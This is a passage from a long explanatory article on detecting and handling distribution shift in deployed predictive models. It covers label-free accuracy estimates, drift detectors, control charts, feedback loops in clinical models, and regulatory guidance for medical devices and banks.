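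Lipton and colleagues' method extends this to any number of classes. A confusion matrix C records, for each true class, how often the model predicts each class. The new prediction frequencies equal C times the new class frequencies, so the analyst recovers the class frequencies by multiplying the prediction frequencies by the inverse of C. Every class must have appeared in the old data, and the model must distinguish between the classes. If the model's sensitivity were 30% and its false alarm rate 20%, the analyst would divide by 0.10 instead of 0.70, and an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged patients would become an error of ten points in π.

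*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes the main alternative, which uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions. The analyst starts with the old class frequencies, adjusts each patient's probability to fit them, averages the adjusted probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeats the last two steps until the frequencies settle. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports a newer method that consistently beat this one on two image datasets.

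All these estimates are wrong if something else has changed. If 10% of patients still have the disease but a new scanner raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 18%, the model will also flag 24% of patients, and the calculation will wrongly show that the disease rate has doubled.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer it predicts. If the average confidence on new cases is 90%, the simplest estimate of accuracy is 90%, but models are often overconfident on unfamiliar data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a threshold instead. They choose a confidence level t so that the share of old test cases below t equals the model's error rate on those cases. They then estimate the new error rate as the share of new cases below t.

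For example, a model gets 920 of 1,000 old test cases right and 80 wrong. Exactly 80 of the old cases have confidence below 0.7, so the threshold t is 0.7. If 150 of 1,000 new cases are below 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 85%. The method needs only the number of cases below t to match the number of errors, even if they are not the same cases.

The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of each of three estimates. The thresholds are for a version that measures confidence by how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a few classes. The disagreement method trains two models separately and estimates the error rate as the share of cases on which they disagree.

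| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living things, same varieties as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new varieties | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new varieties | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

With an error of 0.8 points, the estimates can detect the 11-point drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 without any new labels. But they are poor when the new images contain varieties absent from training, such as new dog breeds. This is a serious weakness, because new kinds of cases are a common reason to doubt a model.

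The accuracy of later methods still depends on the type of change. *ALSA* (2025) compares its two estimators with the threshold method on variants of CIFAR-10. On one newly collected test set, the better of the two had an average error of 0.6 points, compared with 4.6 for the threshold method. The threshold method did better on artificially corrupted images, with an error of 2.3 points against 4.2 for the better new estimator. For radar detectors, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports errors mostly below 10 points, small enough to detect a collapse but not a modest decline.

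### Training models to disagree

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces a test called the Detectron. It searches for models that perform as well as the deployed model on old data but disagree with it on new data. If such models are easy to find, the old data does not determine how to classify the new cases, and the deployed model's predictions for those cases deserve less trust.

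The procedure has three steps:

1. Train up to five new classifiers to match the correct answers on the old data and to contradict the deployed model on the new cases. Each contradiction has a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of new cases, so all of them together count for less than one correct answer on old data.
2. Record the share of new cases on which at least one classifier disagrees with the deployed model.
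3. Repeat this 100 times with fresh samples of old cases in place of the new ones, and raise an alarm if the disagreement on the new cases is higher than in 95% of these repetitions.

A variant that measures how uncertain the whole group of models is, instead of counting disagreements, did best in tests on three datasets where accuracy was known to have fallen. Each cell gives the share of shifts detected with 10 and with 50 new cases.

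| Method | Re-collected CIFAR-10 images | Tissue images from other hospitals | Heart disease records from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the model's outputs | 7%, 12% | 16%, 87% | 13%, 46% |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 3%, 4% | 11%, 59% | 15%, 98% |
| Detectron, uncertainty variant | 35%, 92% | 97%, 100% | 45%, 100% |

Detecting a shift from ten cases would be useful in a small clinic, but the clinic would have to keep the training data and train new models for every check.

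Searching for the model that disagrees most with the deployed one can also give a worst-case limit on the deployed model's error rate. *ODD* (2025) brings such a limit closer to the true error rate on average, but the true error rate then exceeds it somewhat more often.

### The limits of unlabelled data

No method can be reliable for every kind of shift, and the proof is short. Recall the model with a single yes-or-no input whose accuracy fell from 90% to 10% when the relation between input and outcome reversed, and let the outcome be an illness. A thousand new patients arrive, and half of them have a "yes". In world A the old relation still holds, and in world B it has reversed:

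| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill among the 500 with "yes" | 450 | 50 |
| Ill among the 500 with "no" | 50 | 450 |
| The model's accuracy | 90% | 10% |

A method without labels has only the old data and the 1,000 new inputs, which are identical in the two worlds, so it must give the same estimate in both. An estimate of 90% is wrong by 80 points in world B, and an estimate of 50% is wrong by 40 points in each world. A detector has the same limitation. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it raises an alarm 5% of the time in world A, where nothing has changed, and equally often in world B, where the model has failed.

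A randomised method does not help, because it has the same chance of giving each answer in both worlds. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the point that a larger sample does not help either. A million new patients would show more precisely how many have a "yes", but not how many of those are ill.

Without the outcomes, a detector therefore cannot find concept shift when the inputs stay the same. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that a detector can still flag a concept shift if the inputs change at the same time, but it is then responding to the change in the inputs.

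Garg and colleagues state that accuracy on new data can be calculated only if the old data, the new inputs and the analyst's assumptions together allow just one possible relation between the new inputs and their outcomes. An assumption of pure covariate shift meets this condition if every kind of new case also occurs in the old data. The analyst can then reweight the old cases to match the new mix. An assumption of pure label shift can also meet the condition. But the analyst has to know which shift has occurred, because the two assumptions can give different estimates of accuracy.

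Suppose the hospital's only information about its patients is the alarm, which now flags 24% of them. That rate fits label shift and covariate shift equally well. Under label shift, 20% of patients are ill and the alarm is 88% accurate. Under covariate shift, a flagged patient is still ill 47% of the time and an unflagged one 2.4% of the time, so only 13% of patients are ill and the alarm is about 85% accurate.

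*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. This assumption is reasonable for most image benchmarks, because a photograph of a dog still shows a dog however it was taken. The good results in the tables above come largely from such data, so they are weak evidence that the methods would work for loans or influenza searches, where the relation did change.

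### Alarms about harmless shifts

The opposite mistake is to raise an alarm about a change that does not matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a highly statistically significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST's handwritten digits, which are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but this had no important effect on accuracy. In another dataset, a test detected a difference between photographs of objects taken from one side and those taken from the other, but the classifier worked equally well on both.

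Larger samples trigger alarms about smaller shifts, including trivial ones. With n old and n new cases, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm at the 5% level when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). That is 14 percentage points for n = 200 and 1.4 points for n = 20,000. A bank with 20,000 new customers would get an alarm about a 3-point gap, which may be trivial, while a clinic with 200 patients could miss a 10-point gap that matters.

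Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. If nothing has changed and the weeks are independent, a weekly test at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Requiring a p-value below 0.001 lowers that chance to about 5%, but the test can then detect only larger shifts unless it has more data.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed with two chest X-ray models that the choice of what to monitor also matters. Each model turns an image into 1,024 internal numbers and calculates its predictions from them. The team altered those numbers in a direction that the final step ignores, so every prediction stayed the same. Tests on the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, and tests on the outputs never did.

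The team then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. Internal tests raised an alarm for 97% of the changes and output tests for 52%. The average change in predicted probability best indicated how much the probabilities had worsened, while the internal signals were no better than assuming the average amount of worsening every time. But an internal signal best indicated losses in AUROC. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error it cares about before it chooses a monitor. Both models were less accurate on these images than the study's plan required, so the exact figures may not hold for more accurate models.

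### Chest X-rays at the onset of COVID-19

Most of these experiments use artificial shifts. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a real shift in 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. They used a model that classifies X-rays for 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart. To mimic live monitoring, they compared 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier one, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on a compressed version of the images combined with the model's outputs.

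The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but with a delay. Radiologists had already noticed the new pattern in the lungs, so the alarm would have added little to what the hospital knew. The model's average AUROC hardly changed. Kore and colleagues treat this as a failure of performance monitoring to detect an obvious shift, but the shift may equally have done little harm to the model, at least to its ranking of the 14 findings. Calibration could still have worsened while AUROC stayed stable, and COVID-19 itself was not among the findings.

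The team also created shifts by changing the mix of patients. With 4,000 images in each group, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. When they added men to the sample, the test with 4,000 images detected the change only at a 40% increase, and the test with 500 images never came close to detecting it. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. The p-values were not corrected for repeated tests, so a stricter analysis would have detected even less.

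Kore and colleagues see such alarms mainly as a signal that it is time to pay experts to label new cases. An alarm can also reveal that the sample of patients a hospital checks no longer matches the patients it treats. Suppose a model is 92% accurate for men and 80% for women, and staff check 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once the patient mix. They will measure an accuracy of about 91%. If the mix reverses, the true accuracy falls to about 81%, but the monthly check will still show about 91% until someone notices the change and updates the sample.

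### Monitors that test for harm

Recent monitors are designed to ignore harmless shifts. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) give a model a final layer that can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions. Their monitor, D3M, measures how often each version differs from the model's own predictions, and raises an alarm if the highest rate is unusually high compared with samples of old data. Unlike the Detectron, it needs neither the training data nor any new training once the model is in use.

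The team tested D3M on hospital records with a model that predicts death within 14 days. The model, trained on data from before 2018, lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When the team trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older patients, performance fell clearly and D3M detected the change.

D3M was less consistent on small samples. With 50 heart disease records, it detected 69% of shifts on average, but the rate varied widely between training runs. The published comparison with other methods also somewhat favors D3M, because its false alarm limit was 10%, while the other methods' figures match those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained with a limit of 5%.

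Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, start by assuming that a model's accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin. An ordinary test assumes that nothing has changed, so a small sample tends to produce no warning, which users may take as a sign of safety. The filter uses the model's confidence to estimate how likely each prediction is to be correct, then compares the averages for old and new data. It declares the model suitable only if a drop larger than the margin is implausible; otherwise the result is "inconclusive". On satellite images, it detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3 percentage points. However, the estimates of correctness rely on old data, and Pouget's team acknowledges that nothing guarantees their accuracy on new data without further assumptions.

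Another option is to raise an alarm only when one test detects a change in the inputs and a second test estimates harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies foundation models for tabular data, points out that the second test can only remove alarms, so using both never raises more false alarms than using the first alone. But once the data have shifted, no fixed limit on the false alarm rate is possible.

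A few labels can replace many of these assumptions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest using a classifier that distinguishes old cases from new ones, having experts label the new cases it ranks as least like the old, and checking the model on those. In their experiments, labeling 0.1% to 1% of the new cases this way gave a good approximation of the model's accuracy on the new data.

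## Monitoring accuracy once outcomes arrive

Once outcomes arrive, an analyst can count a model's errors instead of inferring them from its inputs. Even when nothing has changed, a model that is wrong 10% of the time will by chance be wrong in 12% of cases in some weeks. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends that hospitals use control charts, which factories developed to monitor production, to distinguish chance from real change.

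### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits that mark its normal range. The simplest type, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single value is more than three standard deviations from the usual average. It detects large jumps quickly but is slow to detect small, lasting ones. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) is better at this because it carries evidence over from one week to the next:

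Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − μ)/σ − k)

Here xₜ is the error rate in week t, and μ and σ are its usual average and standard deviation. The analyst normally sets k to half the rise, in standard deviations, that the chart should detect quickly. The alarm sounds when C exceeds a limit h. Because C cannot fall below zero, a long run of good weeks does not offset later errors.

Suppose a model's weekly error rate is usually 10%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which is what about 225 cases a week would produce. The true rate rises to 13% in week 5. The analyst uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

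| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 9% | 11% | 12% | 10% | 13% | 12% | 14% | 13% | 12% | 14% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in week 10, the sixth week of higher error. A Shewhart chart would not have raised one, because no week's error reached the chart's 16% limit.

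The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of observations before each chart raises an alarm, when both watch for changes in either direction:

| Size of the change | Shewhart chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

A lower limit shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. With h = 3.5, the alarm in the example would have sounded in week 8. The average delay for a change of one standard deviation would fall from about 10 weeks to 7, but false alarms would come about every 100 weeks instead of every 465. The better choice depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes and how much harm a bad model does in three more weeks.

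The CUSUM suits errors that persist in one direction, like those of Google Flu Trends from 2011 to 2013. It can also run case by case. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes a version for yes-or-no results that hospitals use to monitor surgeons. In a chart designed to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 10%, each error adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69 to the sum and each correct prediction subtracts 0.054, so about 13 correct predictions cancel one error.

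### Alarms only for a harmful rise

A CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually give a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose a test that limits the chance of ever giving one, however often the analyst checks it. The test also ignores any rise in error smaller than a chosen tolerance. It raises an alarm when

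L > U + tolerance

U is an upper confidence limit on the model's original error rate. L is a lower confidence limit on its average error rate since deployment, calculated to remain valid under constant checking.

Suppose a model had a 10% error rate on 1,000 test cases, and the analyst tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, a test of this size left about 2.5 points of uncertainty, which would make the upper bound U 12.5%. The alarm sounds when L, the lower bound on the error rate in use, exceeds 17.5%. If the error rate in use is 22% with a margin of 6 points, L is 16% and monitoring continues. Once more cases have reduced the margin to 4 points, L is 18% and the alarm sounds. A true rise of 6 or 7 points may never trigger the alarm, although it exceeds the tolerance. A larger original test would narrow the range of excessive rises that the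 alarm can miss.

Averaging over the whole period of use can also delay an alarm. If a model has a 10% error rate for 10,000 cases and a 20% error rate afterwards, its average takes another 30,000 cases to reach 17.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every point in time and raises an alarm as soon as any test detects a change. This no longer limits false alarms over the model's lifetime and guarantees only a minimum average time before one occurs. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents a later method whose expected delay is shorter for more harmful shifts.

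In an experiment with handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted the images in three ways and set the alarm to tolerate a 10-point drop in accuracy. The alarm went off consistently only when the digits were moved within the frame, which to a person looks like the mildest of the three distortions. A test on the inputs alone might well have flagged all three. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) adapts the approach to data without outcomes, but it has to use estimated errors instead of actual ones.

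### Outcomes that arrive late

A lender that uses a model to predict default within 12 months must wait a year to fully score January's predictions, and it will make loans with the same model in the meantime. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test accepts outcomes that arrive in delayed batches, but it does not shorten the wait for them.

Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest also monitoring an earlier outcome. A hospital that predicts 30-day survival could also check how well the model predicts five-day survival. A lender that predicts defaults within a year could count payments missed in the first three months. If 1,000 new loans usually produce 20 early missed payments and this year's 1,000 produce 35, the lender has a warning nine months before it can count the defaults.

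Early outcomes are useful for monitoring a model's accuracy only while they keep their relation to later ones. Pandemic payment relief broke that relation, so a chart of early missed payments would have shown an improvement while lenders were making loans that later performed worse than they expected.

### Outcomes that never arrive

A lender does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Suppose it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, with an average predicted default risk of 4%, and rejects the other 300, whose average predicted risk is 20%. Of the approved borrowers, 28 default, as predicted. If the rejected group's true risk was 8%, the lender turned away 276 people who would have repaid, but its records are the same as if the model had been right.

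The lender could find out by approving some of these rejected applicants at random. If it lent to 50 of them, it would expect ten defaults at a 20% risk and four at 8%. It would have to accept the extra losses. Without such a sample, retraining would leave the same gap, because the new data include nobody the old model rejected.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a medical example involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might deny ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital will not notice, because none of them receives it.

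### Predictions that change the outcome

In many hospitals the outcome does arrive, but staff have already changed it by acting on the prediction. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as having a 40% risk of a dangerous complication, and the other 900 have a 2% risk. The table compares a hospital that ignores the alerts with one that treats every flagged patient and so prevents three-quarters of their complications.

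| | Alerts ignored | Flagged patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Complications among the 100 flagged | 40 | 10 |
| Complications among the other 900 | 18 | 18 |
| PPV | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 36% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The model flags the same patients in both hospitals and has helped prevent 30 complications in the second, yet every measure of its accuracy is worse there. If treatment prevented 95% of the complications, flagged patients would have the same 2% complication rate as unflagged patients, and the AUROC would be 0.5. Feng, Phillips and colleagues observe that the more effective a model is, the faster its performance will seem to decline.

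Retraining on the second hospital's records would turn this apparent failure into a real one. The new model would predict a 10% risk for patients with these symptoms. If the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk above 20%, it would stop treating these patients, and the 30 complications would return. A third model, trained on the records from that period, would flag the patients again.

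Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this with 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. With sensitivity held at 90%, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. The loss was 8% to 15% when the team built the model after doctors had begun using another that predicted kidney injury. When doctors used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

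These results show that the problem can be large, but they don't establish how large it is in real hospitals, because the researchers had to assume how doctors would respond and how well treatment would work. The researchers recommend that hospitals record which patients' care a model has influenced.

With such records, a hospital could judge the model on untreated patients alone. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions under which this works. The simpler condition is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, doctors' treatment choices are unrelated to the patients' true risk. If doctors then leave untreated 20 of the 100 patients flagged at 40% risk, about eight of those 20 should have the complication. The other condition allows doctors to leave healthier patients untreated, as long as this bias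 stays constant. If untreated patients with a 40% prediction have always had a 30% complication rate, a rise to 45% still indicates a change.

Both conditions become harder to rely on as doctors' trust in a model changes. In one of the team's simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone above a 50% predicted risk and almost nobody below it. When risk changed mainly among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later, because few of those patients remained untreated. When the change also affected low-risk patients, doctors' heavy reliance on the model caused little or no extra delay.

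The cleanest solution is to withhold the predictions for a random sample of patients and measure accuracy among them. This may be unethical if the predictions prevent serious harm, and a hospital would have to weigh that against the risk of not noticing when the predictions become inaccurate.

### Accurate models that cause harm

A model can also appear to improve because its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws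 it from the patients it was helping.

In an invented example, there are 500 patients with each type of tumour, and the treatment makes no difference to the slow-growing type.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survivors among all 1,000 patients | 500 | 400 |
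| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model now ranks patients better because 100 more of the patients it predicted would do poorly have died. In the earlier alerts example, the AUROC fell because the model had helped patients. To interpret a change in AUROC, a hospital therefore needs to know who received treatment before and which patients the model now selects.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital bases treatment on it, using the model has made no difference to outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients whom the change could not help or harm. Calibration would have revealed a change in both examples, because the radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival where 20% survived, and the alert model predicted a 40% risk where 10% had complications. But poor calibration alone does not show whether the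 model or something else caused the change.

The proofs cover a simple case, in which a hospital had treated either everyone or no one and the model splits patients into two groups. They do not show how often accurate models cause harm. The conclusion that a model with stable calibration is "useless" also applies only to treatment decisions, since a hospital might still use the model to plan staffing. But the examples show that accuracy is the wrong final test of a model that guides treatment. The researchers prefer a trial that gives the predictions to randomly chosen doctors and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. MetroHealth's randomised trial of sepsis alerts also measured patients' outcomes.

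### Recalibrating, retraining or switching off

When an alarm reflects a real loss of accuracy, the smallest repair is recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities but keeps the model's ranking. A common method fits only two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The heart surgery model EuroSCORE had come to predict an average mortality of 7.6%, while actual mortality was 2.8%. Setting b to 1 and a to about −1.05 would roughly correct the average and lower a predicted risk of 20% to 8%. This needs few new cases because only a is estimated, but it cannot help if the model now gives the wrong patients the highest risks.

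Retraining can correct how a model ranks cases, but it needs more data and can fit chance patterns. Feng, Phillips and colleagues note that simple updates often work very well in medicine because new cases arrive slowly. Training only on recent data can erase what the model learned earlier, while training on all past data can make it adapt too slowly.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested retraining schedules for a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. The researchers trained the model on data from 2016 and 2017, then simulated its use over the next six years. The average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months, so the more frequent schedule brought no further benefit. The unretrained model got worse mainly between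 2020 and 2022, and a hospital that had assessed the need for updates in 2019 would have seen little reason for them. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine still has no systematic way of studying whether and when to retrain models.

Retraining a model can also delay or prevent alarms from its monitor. In simulations by Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, continual retraining delayed the typical alarm after a large shift by 80 patients, because the updates reduced the errors without fully repairing the model. After a smaller shift, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm, often because retraining had already restored calibration. The team also used real records to test a risk calculator for nausea after surgery. The fixed version set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained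 version remained well calibrated.

However, recalibrating each new version does not always prevent excess false alarms. In another simulation, where nothing had changed, the monitor should have raised an alarm in 10% of runs. It raised one in 19% to 24% of runs for a boosted decision tree model that the team retrained and recalibrated at each update, because the model's probabilities were still slightly off.

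There is less evidence about switching a model off. Doing so is reasonable when staff can no longer respond to the alerts, as at Michigan in April 2020, or when a simple rule does better. A falling score alone is not enough reason. In the example with treated patients, switching off the model with the AUROC of 0.63 would bring back 30 complications. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that hospitals could withdraw beneficial models because their scores have fallen.

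### What hospitals do

Many American hospitals that use predictive models do not check them on their own patients. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 hospitals, of which 65% used predictive models. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 61% of those had evaluated the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. The University of Minnesota reports that hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to make these checks. Hospitals that buy models from outside developers were less likely to make them, though such models may fit their patients less well.

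A local evaluation may also happen only once, before a model enters use. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025), a survey report from ASTP, the US office for health technology policy, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Most of those hospitals did some evaluation or monitoring after introducing it, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own answers and do not show how good the checks were.

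### Rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has moved towards monitoring AI devices in use but had not settled on a framework by its latest steps in 2026. In draft guidance from January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, it advised manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring a device's performance after it goes on sale. On 30 September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure real-world performance and detect changes over time, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

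Industry groups replied that the FDA should use its existing quality rules, which cover complaints, customer feedback and defective products, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. These rules may work for visible malfunctions, but a gradual loss of calibration may produce no complaints because no single prediction is obviously wrong.

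In 2026 the FDA relaxed its oversight of some tools whose recommendations doctors can review. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists new frameworks for real-world evaluation among the agency's priorities for that year but says they are still to come. Another priority was final guidance on change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future updates in advance so that it doesn't have to seek approval for each one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues object that the FDA's earlier principles for such plans focus on predictive performance, which does not show whether a model is harming patients.

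*Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, an April 2026 draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), has separate sections on monitoring, real-world performance and retiring a device.

### Rules for banks

On 17 April 2026, American bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on models, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the new document, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and aimed it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also withdrew 1997 instructions on how examiners should assess credit-scoring models.

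The new guidance is not binding. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still object if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance*. A bank would therefore not face criticism solely for departing from the guidance on monitoring its credit model.

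The guidance covers conventional machine-learning models but excludes generative AI and AI agents (Patomak, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*). The agencies said they would ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and AI agents, before considering further measures.

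## What a record of success justifies when conditions change

Monitoring can reveal that a model has become less accurate, but people often have to decide whether to use it in new conditions before they have any results from them. They usually rely on its track record. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model predicted well in the cases on which people tested it.
2. The new case resembles those cases in the respects on which the model's success depended.
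3. The model will therefore probably predict well in the new case.

Testers can check the first premise by counting errors, although leakage can make the count misleading. Checking the similarity premise requires information about the new case and about why the model succeeded before.

### Why the similarity premise carries the weight

Suppose a model was right in 95% of tests but would be right only half the time if conditions had changed in a way that matters. Someone who is 80% sure that they have not should expect an accuracy of

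0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

If that person is only 40% sure, the expected accuracy falls to 68%. Further tests under the old conditions would not show whether 80% or 40% is the right level of confidence.

Google Flu Trends shows why a longer record may not help. Its good results in ordinary winters fitted two hypotheses, that its search terms tracked influenza and that they tracked winter. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after the results are in:

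new odds = old odds × P(results | terms track influenza) / P(results | terms track winter)

If both hypotheses predict the same results every winter, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many winters the record covers. An outbreak in spring would distinguish them. If the model had a 90% chance of tracking the outbreak under the first hypothesis and 10% under the second, one success would turn even odds into nine to one in favor of the first.

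A varied record can therefore support the premise that new conditions resemble past ones, but only for the kinds of change it includes, and no record from before 2020 included a national lockdown. Someone still has to judge which differences between past and new conditions matter.

Success also does not show that a model has found the real causes. Galli (2023) disputes Pietsch's argument that reliable predictions and effective interventions support this conclusion for machine learning, on the grounds that observational data fit more than one causal explanation. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two models whose outputs both match a phenomenon perfectly, although only one shares the phenomenon's structure. Real tests cover a limited range of conditions, so two such models could give the same results on every test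 and different results once conditions change.

### Reliability as a reason to trust opaque models

Nobody can follow every step of a large computation, so its users need some other reason to believe the result. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, propose "computational reliabilism", which allows researchers to believe a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso today makes a good one tomorrow more likely if it came from a reliable machine rather than by luck from an unreliable one.

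They name four grounds for calling a simulation reliable: checks of the code and of its results against observations, agreement between different models, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. By history they mean mainly the record of the techniques used in a simulation, including failures, rather than one model's test score. They acknowledge that a method with a good history in one field may be unreliable in a completely different field. Reliability carries over only to "a similar situation", and their theory assumes this similarity rather than establishing it.

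A useful further requirement is that researchers who trust a testing procedure be able to give reasons for thinking it is reliable. Epic would have had trouble meeting this requirement for its sepsis model, because its evaluation relied on billing codes.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) applies a later version of the theory to machine learning and lists acceptance across scientific communities as one sign of reliability. Acceptance by users is weaker evidence if they all rely on the same developer's figures.

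Reliability also depends on which cases the evaluator counts, as it did for the Epic model at Michigan. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that doctors can outperform a model at one level of detail and do worse than it at another, with no obvious reason to prefer one level.

### Agreement with past data in an open system

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that agreement with past data cannot verify a model of nature. They give the example of someone who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." A visitor who finds the writer at home cannot conclude that it is raining. Likewise, a model that matches the data may still be incorrect.

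One reason a successful model can fail when conditions change is that its errors may have canceled out before. Suppose 100 units of water enter an underground reservoir each year and 100 leave it, but a model puts both at 120. It correctly predicts a steady water level, so its record in normal years doesn't reveal the mistake. In a drought that halves the inflow, the reservoir loses 50 units, but the model predicts a loss of 60.

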